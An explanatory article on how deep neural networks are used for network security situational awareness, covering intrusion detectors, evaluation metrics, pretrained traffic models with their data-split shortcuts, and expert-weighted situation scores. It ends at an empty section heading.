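# Deep neural networks for cybersecurity situational awareness: how they work and where they fail

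## What is situational awareness in cybersecurity?

Situational awareness in cybersecurity is knowing what is happening on a computer network, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Defenders need all three because an attack often involves several steps across several machines, and any one step can look like normal activity. Researchers, who often call the subject "network security situational awareness", have built many kinds of software to provide it. Some of it uses deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

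The concept comes from aviation. Its standard definition is by Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Endsley (1994), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, divides awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In perception, a person takes in "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". For a pilot, these include other aircraft, mountains and warning lights, with their positions and speeds. In comprehension, the person combines these elements and judges what they mean for their goals. For example, a pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place can infer something about the enemy pilots' intentions. In projection, the person predicts what will happen next. The pilot can then estimate how the enemy will attack and has time to choose a response. Endsley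 adds that a novice may perceive as much as an expert but comprehend far less.

Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password and logs in to the employee's computer. From there the attacker moves to a file server and copies customer records to a machine outside the company. Security analysts call these steps credential access, lateral movement and exfiltration. *A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) takes these names from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

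Perception means noticing, among many other odd events, a login to a computer at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address, then a connection from that computer to a server it has never contacted before. Comprehension means connecting the two events by recognising that the same account is behind both, that its owner is on holiday, and that someone else therefore probably has the password. Projection means expecting the intruder to copy records out of the server, so that the analyst can cut its outside connections before that happens.

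How much an analyst must know before acting can vary even within one attack. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded attack on a web server in which the intruder gained remote control, ran malicious programs and tried to inject code into the machine's login service. The events before a late warning were enough to identify it as genuine. An earlier warning was preceded only by a short-lived program and a failed outgoing connection, which harmless software can also produce, so later events were needed to tell it apart from a false alarm.

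### The data and the people who work with them

Most of the raw data in the password example comes from logs and flows. A log is a computer's or program's own list of events, such as logins, programs started and files opened. A flow is a summary of one network conversation. *DeepChronos* (2026), a system for detecting multi-step attacks, uses flow records that hold the protocol, the two endpoints and their ports, the direction, the duration and the volume of traffic. It doesn't need the content, so it can work on encrypted traffic, but it does not cover activity that stays on one machine and leaves no trace on the network. In the example, a flow record would show a large transfer leaving the file server, but not that the transfer held customer records. The login log would show which account the intruder used, but not that its password had been stolen.

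An intrusion detection system searches such records and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Some systems compare activity with descriptions of known attacks, which works well for those attacks but misses new ones. Others learn or define what is normal and flag departures from it. These can catch unfamiliar attacks, but they also flag much harmless behaviour because normal activity keeps changing.

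The alerts go to the security operations centre, the team that investigates them and responds to attacks. First-tier analysts check each alert before passing it to colleagues or acting on it. They have to gather the related logs and flows and work out how the events connect. According to Karunasingha and colleagues, a team can realistically investigate only a small fraction of the alerts. Teams therefore lack attention and context much more than they lack warnings.

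### How the idea reached networks

Tim Bass, a network security consultant who worked with the US Air Force, brought situational awareness to cybersecurity at the end of the 1990s. He presented a conference paper on the subject in May 1999, followed by *a glimpse into the future of id* (Bass and Gruber, 1999) later that year and *Intrusion Detection Systems and Multisensor Data Fusion* (Bass, 2000). A review, *Analysis framework of network security situational awareness and comparison of implementation methods* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2019), dates the proposal to 1990, about nine years too early.

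Bass complained that detection systems missed serious attacks while flooding their operators with false alarms. During an attack on Langley, a US Air Force base, they failed to detect much of the mass email that crashed important mail servers. Bass proposed using data fusion, a military technique for combining readings from many different sensors into one estimate of the situation. Bass and Gruber compared the future network operator to an air traffic controller, who relies on electronics to pick out objects against background noise, track them and estimate the threat they pose. On a network, the sensors would be traffic recorders, system logs and existing detection systems. Their data would be combined to estimate who the intruder was, what they were doing, how fast the attack was going and how severe it might become.

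At level 0 of the fusion, the software filters and calibrates the raw readings. At level 1 it aligns their times, weights them and pairs those that belong together. In the password example, this would match the login on one machine with the connection to the other. Level 2 groups matched events by common origin, common target or coordinated behaviour, and Bass places the start of situational knowledge here. Level 3 compares the groups with known patterns of attack to assess the threat and what may follow. Level 4 feeds the result back to the start, for example so that the sensors give the suspect account a higher priority.

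Data volume was an obstacle from the start. Bass and Gruber calculated that a router handling 100,000 packets a second, with 14 bytes logged for each, would produce about 1.4 megabytes every second from that one sensor. They concluded that sensors must reduce their data locally before sending it on.

Bass's scheme closely resembles Endsley's but has different origins. The reference lists of the 1999 article and the 2000 paper include works on data fusion and intrusion detection, but none by Endsley. Endsley was explaining how people come to understand a situation, while Bass was designing a machine to process sensor data for them. Later surveys treat the two as a single tradition, which has caused some of the confusion in the field.

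### The difference from intrusion detection

Li and colleagues contrast situational awareness with intrusion detection in its inputs, outputs and purpose. Situational awareness uses all the inputs of a detection system, plus that system's alerts and information about the network as a whole. A detection system warns that an attack is present, while situational awareness should describe the state of the whole network and how it is likely to change. Detection helps administrators stop an attack that has left traces, whereas situational awareness should help them change the network's configuration before the next one. For the stolen password, a detection system might issue two unconnected alerts, but a situational awareness system should report one compromised account and one server in danger.

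That is a fair statement of the ambition, but in practice the line between intrusion detection and situational awareness is less clear. Li and colleagues held that intrusion detection could not handle multi-step attacks. Yet *DeepChronos*, a detection system, raises an alarm only after several phases of an attack have appeared in a consistent order. Alavizadeh and colleagues found in 2021 that most approaches to situational awareness concentrated on lower-level techniques, such as correlating alerts or analysing vulnerabilities. Experts still did the higher-level work by hand. A paper's title is therefore not a reliable guide to whether its software performs intrusion detection or situational awareness.

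### Three engineering stages and three levels of awareness

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) concede in *Survey of Technology in Network Security Situation Awareness* that engineers have no agreed definition of cybersecurity situational awareness. But engineers most often divide the work into the same three stages: extracting the elements of the situation, assessing it and predicting it. These stages resemble Endsley's levels closely enough that many authors treat them as the same.

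| Endsley's level | Engineering stage | Typical product of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Element extraction | Cleaned and combined data on traffic, alerts, weaknesses and network layout |
| Comprehension | Situation assessment | An index of how secure the network is |
| Projection | Situation prediction | Future values of the index, or expected security events |

The match is best in the first row, but it is only partial. Perception in Endsley's sense concerns the elements relevant to someone's goals, but software can collect a record that nobody looks at.

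The gap is wider in the second row. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that calculates separate indices for the network's operation, its weaknesses and the threats to it, then merges them into one. An administrator can see from the merged index that Tuesday was worse than Monday, but not that an intruder is using a stolen password. Comprehension would require that kind of explanation, and a reconstruction of the attack comes much closer to providing it.

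Prediction in the engineering sense also differs from Endsley's projection, which is about the future actions of the elements themselves. A forecast that the index will fall tomorrow may be correct and still not indicate which server the intruder will try next. Each engineering stage also needs the output of the one before, whereas the *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (2021) describes Endsley's levels as ascending degrees of awareness, not linear stages.

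The deepest difference concerns who or what is aware. For Endsley, situational awareness is a person's knowledge at a given moment, separate from both the data on the screen and the decision that follows. Endsley's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down a commercial airliner. The error lay in the crew's belief that the aircraft was hostile, not in their rule for dealing with hostile aircraft (warn it, then fire if it ignores the warning).

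Most engineering papers use "awareness" for something that software produces. Karunasingha and colleagues, for instance, equate perception with alerts, comprehension with graphs of causally linked events, and projection with predictions. They state that they study whether the information is available and do not model the limits of human cognition. This is a reasonable way to build and test a program, but an accurate output improves an analyst's awareness only if the analyst reads it, understands it and has reason to believe it. Finding out whether that happens requires tests on people. Human attention is limited, so better awareness of one thing can reduce awareness of another. Endsley also warned that automation may increase the need for situational awareness, because operators who no longer work actively with the information may lose track of it. *Gaps and opportunities in situational awareness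 for cybersecurity* lists understanding awareness from the human operator's point of view among the field's open research problems.

### How a deep network learns, and how researchers score it

A deep neural network is a series of layers that perform simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. To train a network to recognise attacks, researchers give it flows that they have already labelled as attack or harmless, each described by numbers such as duration and bytes sent. The last layer produces a probability that the flow is an attack, and a loss function measures the error. When the flow is an attack and the network gives it probability *p*, a common choice of loss is −ln *p*, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 for 0.9. The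 training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The researchers then test the network on flows that they held back from training, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on anything else. Where labels are missing, they can train the network on another task, such as compressing and rebuilding normal traffic.

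Suppose researchers measure a detector on a day with 100,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks. The detector raises alerts on 80 of the attack flows and misses the other 20. It also raises alerts on 999 of the 99,900 harmless flows.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
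- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 80 out of 1,079, or about 7.4%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.14 here. It is high only when both are high.

Because attacks are so rare, more than nine in ten alerts are false even with a false positive rate of only 1%. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, does not reflect this. This detector's accuracy is 99.0%, while a program that never raised an alert would reach 99.9%.

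Forecasts of a numerical score need a different measure, usually root mean square error. Researchers square the difference between each forecast and the actual value, average the squares and take the square root. If the actual scores on three days are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, and the forecasts are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, the error is about 0.065, in the same units as the score. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight. A low error means that the forecasts were close to the scores researchers later calculated, but it isn't evidence that those scores reflect how secure the network was.

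## How do deep networks detect attacks in traffic and logs?

Detecting attacks belongs to the perception level of situational awareness, and the deep network performs only one step of detection. Other programs first turn traffic records and logs into numbers, put the numbers on a common scale and group them into time windows. A threshold applied to the network's output then determines which records cause an alert.

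### From a record to an alert

Many detectors train on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of simulated traffic recorded over five days, with 14 kinds of attack. Each row describes one flow by features such as its duration, packet count and bytes per second. In *Deep Learning-Based Multidimensional Assessment for Network Security Situations*, Liu and Yao (2025) deleted the timestamp and a duplicate column from this data. They replaced missing values with zero, and infinite values (which arise when a program divides by a duration of zero) with a number just above the column's maximum. They then used 70% of the flows for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

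Scaling comes next, because a byte count in the millions would otherwise outweigh a feature that is always 0 or 1. The usual method is to subtract the feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. In an example from *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), the mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 3,000, so a value of 11,000 becomes 2.0. Both figures have to come from the training data alone. If researchers calculate them from the whole dataset, information about the test flows leaks into training, and the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns that this often makes a detector look better than it is.

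A time window is a run of consecutive records that the network reads together. If the window holds ten flows with 42 features each, the input is a table of ten rows and 42 columns. The window then slides forward to take in newer flows. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) found that most studies still classify each flow in isolation, which loses the links between the steps of an attack like the one with the stolen password.

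### Learning named attacks or learning normal activity

How the network uses the window depends on its training. A supervised classifier learns from labelled flows and outputs a label, such as "port scan" or "harmless". Liu and Yao built one that reached 99.77% accuracy on CICIDS2017. But two kinds of flooding attack and port scanning make up 93% of the attack flows in their test set, and the classifier found at least 99.9% of each. It found only 41% of the 301 flows in which someone was guessing passwords on a web page. It found 50% of the SQL injection flows, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, but the test set had only four. The training set had 15. Liu and Yao added artificial examples made by blending real ones, but blends of so few flows give the network little new to learn from.

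An anomaly detector learns only normal activity, so it doesn't need labelled attacks. This helps on a new network or when a new attack appears. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) points out that a supervised detector leaves a new network exposed until somebody has collected and labelled enough examples. The anomaly detector's weakness is that it outputs only a number for how unusual a record is. An analyst still has to find out whether the record came from an intruder, a new program or the monthly backup.

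### Autoencoders and the threshold

The autoencoder is the most common deep anomaly detector, and it suits single records that look unusual on their own. It compresses a record through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, the layers shrink to 64 and then 32 units before expanding again. The middle layer is too narrow to copy everything, so the network learns the regularities of the normal traffic it is trained on, such as the way bytes rise with packets. When a record breaks those regularities, the network rebuilds it inaccurately.

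The measure of "wrong" is usually the mean squared error. For a record with *n* features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, rebuilt as *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

error = [(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²] ÷ *n*.

Suppose a flow has three scaled features, 0.3, −0.5 and 2.0, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.1, −0.3 and 1.1. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.81, and their average is about 0.30.

Whether 0.30 is high depends on the errors that normal traffic produces. A common rule sets the threshold at the mean of those errors plus *k* standard deviations. If the mean is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.02 and *k* is 3, the threshold is 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.16, so the flow raises an alert. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Network Security Situation Awareness and Pre-Alarm* (Wang, 2026) makes the rule adaptive by recalculating the mean and standard deviation from recent normal records, with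 *k* between 2 and 3. If a busy working day pushes the mean to 0.14 and the standard deviation to 0.03, the threshold for *k* = 3 rises to 0.23, and ordinary heavy traffic no longer raises alerts. An attacker who increases the errors slowly enough could raise the threshold in the same way.

The choice of *k* matters a lot on a big network. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal records would exceed the threshold at *k* = 2 and about 0.13% at *k* = 3. At 150,000 records a second, the average load in Wang's test, even *k* = 3 would flag around 200 normal records a second.

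Outliers also easily distort thresholds of this kind, as *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) notes. In the example above, adding a single stray error of 1.10 to 99 ordinary ones would raise the threshold from 0.16 to about 0.41, and the suspicious flow would no longer be flagged. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* instead uses the 95th percentile of the errors in a validation set. This resists outliers, but if the validation traffic is all normal, it flags one normal record in twenty by design. The field has no standard rule, according to *Determinação Automática de Limiar de Detecção de Ataques em Redes de Computadores* (Miranda, da Cruz and Loiola, 2025), which tries three machine-learning methods for setting the threshold automatically.

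Autoencoders can run on very little computing power. *Kitsune* (2018), an early system made of many small autoencoders, learned continuously from live traffic and could run on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

### Recurrent networks for unusual sequences

An autoencoder that reads one record at a time will miss an attack whose records are all normal but come in the wrong order. Recurrent networks address this by carrying a memory from one record to the next. In the LSTM, the most widely used kind, the memory at step *t* is a list of numbers *C*ₜ, and the output is another list, *h*ₜ. At each step the cell takes the new record *x*ₜ and its own previous output *h*ₜ₋₁ and calculates the following:

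- Forget gate: *f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₁), the share of the old memory to keep.
- Input gate: *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₂), the share of the new information to store.
- New information: *g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₃).
- Updated memory: *C*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ.
- Output gate: *o*ₜ = σ(*W*₄[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₄), the share of the memory to reveal.
- Output: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*C*ₜ).

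The *W*s and *b*s are weights that the network learns. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. If one item of the old memory is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is 0.4, the updated item is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. A forget gate close to 1 lets the cell keep information about a strange login while it processes many routine flows.

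To use an LSTM as an anomaly detector, researchers train it on normal sequences to predict the next record. They then measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual records and flag those above a threshold, as they do with the autoencoder's error.

*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) compares a plain autoencoder with models that have a memory, using messages sent between equipment in an electrical substation. Both separated attacks from normal traffic fairly well, each with an area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random normal message) above 0.87. The models with a memory were best at catching replay attacks, where an intruder resends genuine messages and only the message counters are out of order. The plain autoencoder may do as well on a forged message injected at a single moment. The study advises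 operators to recalibrate the thresholds on their own normal traffic before relying on either.

El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that LSTMs also have drawbacks. They retain less information about events far back in a long sequence, and they are slow because each step has to wait for the previous one. Some versions read the sequence in both directions and score better in tests, but they need later records, so they are useful only for examining an attack afterwards.

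### Convolution and attention

A convolutional network slides a small filter along its input and responds wherever a short pattern appears, such as a burst of tiny packets. Liu and Yao's classifier uses filters 3, 5 and 7 positions wide to catch patterns of different lengths. This method makes more sense along a time axis than along the columns of a single flow record, because the order of the columns is arbitrary. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* argues that moving "duration" away from "bytes" would change which patterns the filter can detect. According to El Mahdaouy and colleagues, most "temporal" convolutional detectors for flow data work on the features of individual flows or on short fixed windows. Liu and Yao's may be one of them. They describe it as tracing slow port scans over time, but none of the preparation steps they list arranges the flows into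 sequences.

Attention compares every record in a window with every other and gives each one a weight. Suppose the network is processing a large outgoing transfer and scores an earlier odd login 2 and two routine page loads 0 each. The standard formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the login a weight of 0.79 and each page load about 0.11. The network then averages the records using these weights, so the login counts most however long ago it happened. The same calculation can weight the features within one record. Attention is the core of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it handles long attacks better than an LSTM does. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length, so 100 flows require 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 flows require a million.

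### A complete system: Wang (2026)

Wang's system uses stream-processing software to turn incoming logs into 42 features, including traffic rate, protocol mix and session duration. An LSTM with two layers of 128 cells reads the sequence, while an autoencoder examines the current record. A graph neural network treats hosts and users as nodes and their connections as edges, so a server in regular contact with a known malicious address becomes more suspect.

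Each part produces a probability that something is wrong, and a logistic regression combines the three:

*p* = σ(β₀ + β₁*p*₁ + β₂*p*₂ + β₃*p*₃).

With made-up weights of −4 for β₀ and 3 for the others, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 combine to about 0.95. If only the LSTM gives a high probability, 0.9, and the others give 0.1, the result is only 0.33. With these weights, agreement raises the result more than one high probability does, but the actual weights are learned in training.

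The system combines the two approaches to training. The autoencoder learns from normal traffic only, but Wang then fine-tunes the LSTM and the graph network on labelled attacks. Wang describes the LSTM's output both as a prediction of the next features and as a single risk score, but doesn't explain how the two are related.

Wang used the CICIDS2017 dataset to compare the full system with reduced versions of it and with older methods, including Snort, a widely used detector that matches traffic against written rules.

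| Detector | F1 on CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 |
| Without the graph network | 0.87 |
| Without the autoencoder | 0.85 |
| LSTM alone | 0.81 |
| Fuzzy threshold system | 0.76 |
| Adaptive-control detector | 0.71 |
| Snort | 0.68 |

The full system's recall was 0.91, which implies a precision of about 0.95. Each part seems to contribute, though Wang reports no version without the LSTM. Removing the autoencoder hurt performance more than removing the graph network, but Wang gives the graph network most of the credit. Wang also reports detecting 89.5% of "APT" attacks (long, stealthy intrusions by skilled groups). CICIDS2017 has no class of that name, and Wang doesn't specify which flows count as APT attacks.

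The second test used two weeks of traffic from a provincial government's cloud in China. The system handled up to 183,000 records a second on six machines, with an average delay below 300 milliseconds. If these figures are right, the system is fast enough for live use. But Wang reports about 4.2 terabytes of data in total, and two weeks at 150,000 records a second would mean only about 23 bytes per record, which is very little for a log entry.

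Wang's main reported result from the cloud is a cut in alarms of over 65%, which comes from a rule applied after detection. When alarms of the same type keep arriving from the same source, their weight is multiplied by *e*^(−0.1) every hour, falling to 37% after ten hours. Once the accumulated weight is low enough, the system files further repeats without showing them to anyone. This reduced the daily total from 12,000 to about 1,800, a cut of 85%, not 65%. The 65% appears to be the share of the original alarms that were duplicates.

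Analysts would welcome fewer repeated alerts, but that doesn't mean fewer false alarms, and 1,800 alerts a day is still one every 48 seconds. Wang reports no precision, recall or false positive rate for the cloud. The claim that the system missed no critical events is based on simulated attacks that Wang injected into the traffic, such as slow password guessing and hidden tunnels. The test therefore shows that the system can keep up with a large network, but not how many real intrusions it would find there.

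### Models pretrained on raw traffic

All the detectors above depend on features a person chose. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained large networks directly on the bytes of packets, copying the method behind language models. They first pretrain the network on huge amounts of unlabelled traffic with parts hidden, and it learns to fill in the gaps. According to *Talk Like a Packet* (2026), ET-BERT hides bytes within a burst of packets and learns to judge whether two pieces of traffic have the same origin, while YaTC arranges a flow as an image and hides 90% of its patches. Researchers then fine-tune the network on a smaller labelled set, most often to recognise which application or website produced encrypted traffic.

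The developers of these models reported accuracies of up to 98%. This was surprising, because good encryption makes bytes look random, and nobody can predict a random byte from its neighbours. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the success came from how researchers had divided the data. Earlier tests split traffic packet by packet, so packets from one conversation landed in both the training set and the test set. Packets in a conversation carry sequence numbers that start at a random value and count upwards, so a network can use them to match a test packet to a conversation in the training set and copy its label. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) calls such a clue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset because of how researchers collected the data, but fails elsewhere.

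Zhao and colleagues tested this by having ET-BERT tell 120 websites apart. Its accuracy was 97.4% under the old split, but fell to 19.5% when they scrambled the sequence numbers and similar fields in the test packets, and to 28.0% when they kept each conversation wholly on one side of the split. They also replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random numbers, fine-tuned it under the old split and got 97.1%, so the pretraining had contributed almost nothing. Decision trees using header fields chosen by experts beat every pretrained model they tried on this packet-level task, though the trees too relied heavily on network addresses.

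Keeping conversations together doesn't remove every shortcut. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) trained a smaller neural network without raw bytes and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. On one dataset, it scored 0.992 with a random split and 0.567 when each recording was kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. On a second dataset, that change made no difference, but testing only on servers absent from training cut the score from 0.780 to 0.588. As a quick check before any training, they suggest testing how well a simple decision tree does with the server's address alone. On the first dataset, it scored 0.999. Splitting by time also lowered scores in *SEROA* (2026), where ET-BERT and two similar models scored above 90% on a random split and about 75% when trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic.

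The early results were badly inflated, but pretraining may still be useful. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that the signal a model can legitimately learn is in the partly readable handshake that opens an encrypted connection. Their own model identified websites with 90.4% accuracy from the first five packets in each record. Scrambling the contents of the last four packets lowered accuracy only to 89.0%, while scrambling the contents of the first lowered it to 61.1%.

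They also found a flaw in ET-BERT's pretraining, which splits traffic into overlapping pairs of bytes. A hidden byte is often still visible in the neighboring pair, so the network can copy it without learning anything. Their own model predicts single bytes instead. With addresses and ports masked and conversations kept together, it beat decision-tree methods by 6 to 31 percentage points of macro-F1 on four tasks. It did badly on Tor, which wraps traffic in further layers of encryption, and on isolated packets from the website dataset, where decision trees did much better.

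Making better use of what a model has already learned can also help. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined four pretrained models and found that their internal representations of flows were crowded together, with an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Correcting for this raised F1 by as much as 0.35 without changing the models' design.

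Most of this evidence is about recognising applications, which are easier to label than attacks. In *NetVAD*, Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) tested whether pretraining helps detect intrusions. They took netFound, a pretrained traffic model, kept its weights fixed and trained an autoencoder on its representations of normal flows, which excluded addresses, ports and packet contents. On ToN-IoT, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, macro-F1 was 95.9%, against 19.0% for the same design without pretraining. That design is a weak baseline, though. An isolation forest, a much simpler method that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, reached 88.9% on ordinary flow features. On IoT-23, a harder dataset, NetVAD's lead over the isolation forest was wider, at 47.6% against 17.5%. NetVAD found nearly all the traffic of one botnet there but only 3.4% of port scans, because each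 scan was a single packet, which was simple enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct accurately and so fail to flag.

Even the detector that did well on ToN-IoT would be hard to use in a security operations centre, because most of its alerts would be false. Fürst and colleagues used some labelled attacks to set the threshold and accepted a false positive rate of about 5%. Precision was still 99.9%, but only because attacks far outnumber normal flows in the test set. If 100 of every 100,000 flows were attacks, as in the earlier example, the same detector would raise about 96 true alerts and 5,000 false ones.

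## How is the state of a whole network turned into one score?

A security operations centre that receives 1,800 alerts a day can't tell from the alerts alone whether today is worse than yesterday. The assessment stage usually produces a situation score, which is meant to make that comparison possible. The score is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, for the security state of the network over a period. Papers call it the "situation value" and often divide its range into five bands, from safe (below 0.2) to serious (above 0.8).

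In most deep-learning papers, the score combines the detected attacks with a measure of how much each kind of attack matters. (Older systems often used evidence theory or Bayesian networks.) The deep network detects the attacks, but people decide how much each kind matters, and most of the difficulties with scores come from those decisions.

### LSTM-DT: probability times impact

The LSTM-DT model shows the construction clearly. Zhang, Kang and Xiao (2021), in *Research on Network Security Situation Awareness Based on the LSTM-DT Model*, built it for UNSW-NB15, a public dataset that mixes normal traffic with nine types of artificially generated attack. It works in four steps:

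1. An autoencoder compresses the features of each traffic record. Unlike the detectors described earlier, the model makes no use of the rebuilding error and keeps only the compressed features.
2. An LSTM reads the compressed records in order and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, which the model treats as the probability of an attack.
3. A decision tree, which sorts records by a series of questions about their features, names the type of attack. The LSTM's output is one of the things it can ask about.
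4. The model multiplies the probability by a fixed impact for that type. The average over a window of 10, 20 or 40 records is the situation score.

For example, the LSTM gave one record a probability of 0.97, and the tree classified it as an exploit (an attack on a software flaw). Exploits have an impact of 0.473, so the record contributed 0.97 × 0.473 = 0.459.

### Where the impact comes from

The impact figures come from the analytic hierarchy process, which T. L. Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh developed in the early 1970s. Experts compare indicators two at a time. A 1 means that both matter equally, a 3 that the first matters slightly more, and a 9 that it matters far more. The opposite comparison gets the reciprocal. Zhang, Kang and Xiao chose three indicators: the share of packets lost, the change in traffic from one period to the next, and throughput. Their experts' judgments,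 with the resulting weights, were:

| | Packet loss | Change in traffic | Throughput | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Change in traffic | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| Throughput | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |

One common way to get the weights is to multiply the *n* numbers in each row and take the *n*th root. The rows give ∛6 = 1.82, ∛(1/6) = 0.55 and ∛1 = 1, which add up to 3.37. Dividing each by the total gives 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30. Packet loss was rated only "slightly more important" than a change in traffic, but it gets more than three times the weight.

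The experts' judgments may contradict one another. Here, packet loss matters three times as much as a change in traffic and twice as much as throughput, so throughput should matter 1.5 times as much as a change in traffic. The experts put it at 2. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are:

consistency index = (λ − *n*) ÷ (*n* − 1), and consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index.

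λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. To find it, multiply the matrix by the list of weights, divide each result by the matching weight and average the answers. It equals *n* when the judgments agree perfectly and exceeds *n* when they don't. The random index is the average consistency index of matrices filled in at random, 0.58 for three indicators. In this case λ is 3.0092, the consistency index is 0.0046 and the ratio is 0.0079, far below the usual limit of 0.10.

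Passing this test shows only that the experts' judgments were consistent with one another. If they had reversed every judgment, so that packet loss mattered least and a change in traffic most, the consistency ratio would still be 0.0079, because reversing the judgments transposes the matrix, which leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. The weights, however, would become 0.16, 0.54 and 0.30.

To apply the weights, the model grades each type of attack from 1 (most serious) to 4 on each indicator and converts the grade into a utility of 1 ÷ grade. The impact is the weighted sum of the utilities. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an attack has grades of 2, 1 and 4. Its utilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.25, and its impact is

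0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.60.

With an attack probability of 0.9, a record of this type would contribute 0.54 to the score.

With the real weights, the model produced these impacts, among others:

| Type of traffic | Grades (loss, change, throughput) | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Shellcode | 1, 2, 2 | 0.77 |
| Denial of service | 3, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| Reconnaissance | 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 |
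| Backdoors | 2, 3, 2 | 0.47 |
| Worms | 2, 2, 3 | 0.45 |
| Normal | 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 |

Few analysts would accept this ranking. It rates fuzzers, which feed a program random input to see whether it breaks, as more than twice as harmful as backdoors, which give an intruder lasting access. It also places reconnaissance, in which the attacker only gathers information, above backdoors and worms. Fuzzers rank first because their traffic lost the most packets and was the slowest, and the grading treats slow traffic as the most serious. The reversed judgments would have put denial of service (0.62) above shellcode (0.58), with the same consistency ratio.

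The indicators measure how traffic moves, which is a poor guide to the harm an attack does. When the intruder with the stolen password copies customer records over a fast, healthy connection, no packets are lost and throughput is high. A type of attack with traffic like that would get a grade of 4 on all three indicators and an impact of 0.25, the same as normal traffic.

### What the 95% and the 87% measure

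Zhang, Kang and Xiao report an accuracy of 95% for situational awareness and 87% for recognising attacks. The 95% means that the model's score fell into the same risk band as the "real value" in 19 of 20 windows of ten records each. Accuracy dropped to 90% for windows of 20 records and 80% for windows of 40. A simpler recurrent network scored 80%, 65% and 50% at the same three window sizes. The model improves on that baseline, but with 20 windows, each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

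The paper doesn't explain where the real values come from. They were probably calculated by applying the same formula to the dataset's correct labels. If so, the 95% measures how little the detector's mistakes change the score. Exploits and backdoors, for example, have the same impact, so the model can mistake one for the other and still get the score exactly right.

The 87% in the paper refers to two results. The LSTM correctly classifies 87% of records as attack or normal with a threshold of 0.5, and the decision tree names the right type for 87%, compared with 74% for an earlier method. The average again covers large differences between attack types: 97.3% for one common type, 70.9% for exploits and 36.4% for worms, of which the test set had only 44.

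The paper prints ten consecutive records in full. The model classified all ten as attacks, eight of them exploits, and nine had a probability of at least 0.96. Their average score is 0.505, or "medium risk". With these impact values, even a window in which every record was classified as a backdoor with probability 1 could not score above medium, and only fuzzers could reach the top band.

### A network that learns to copy a formula

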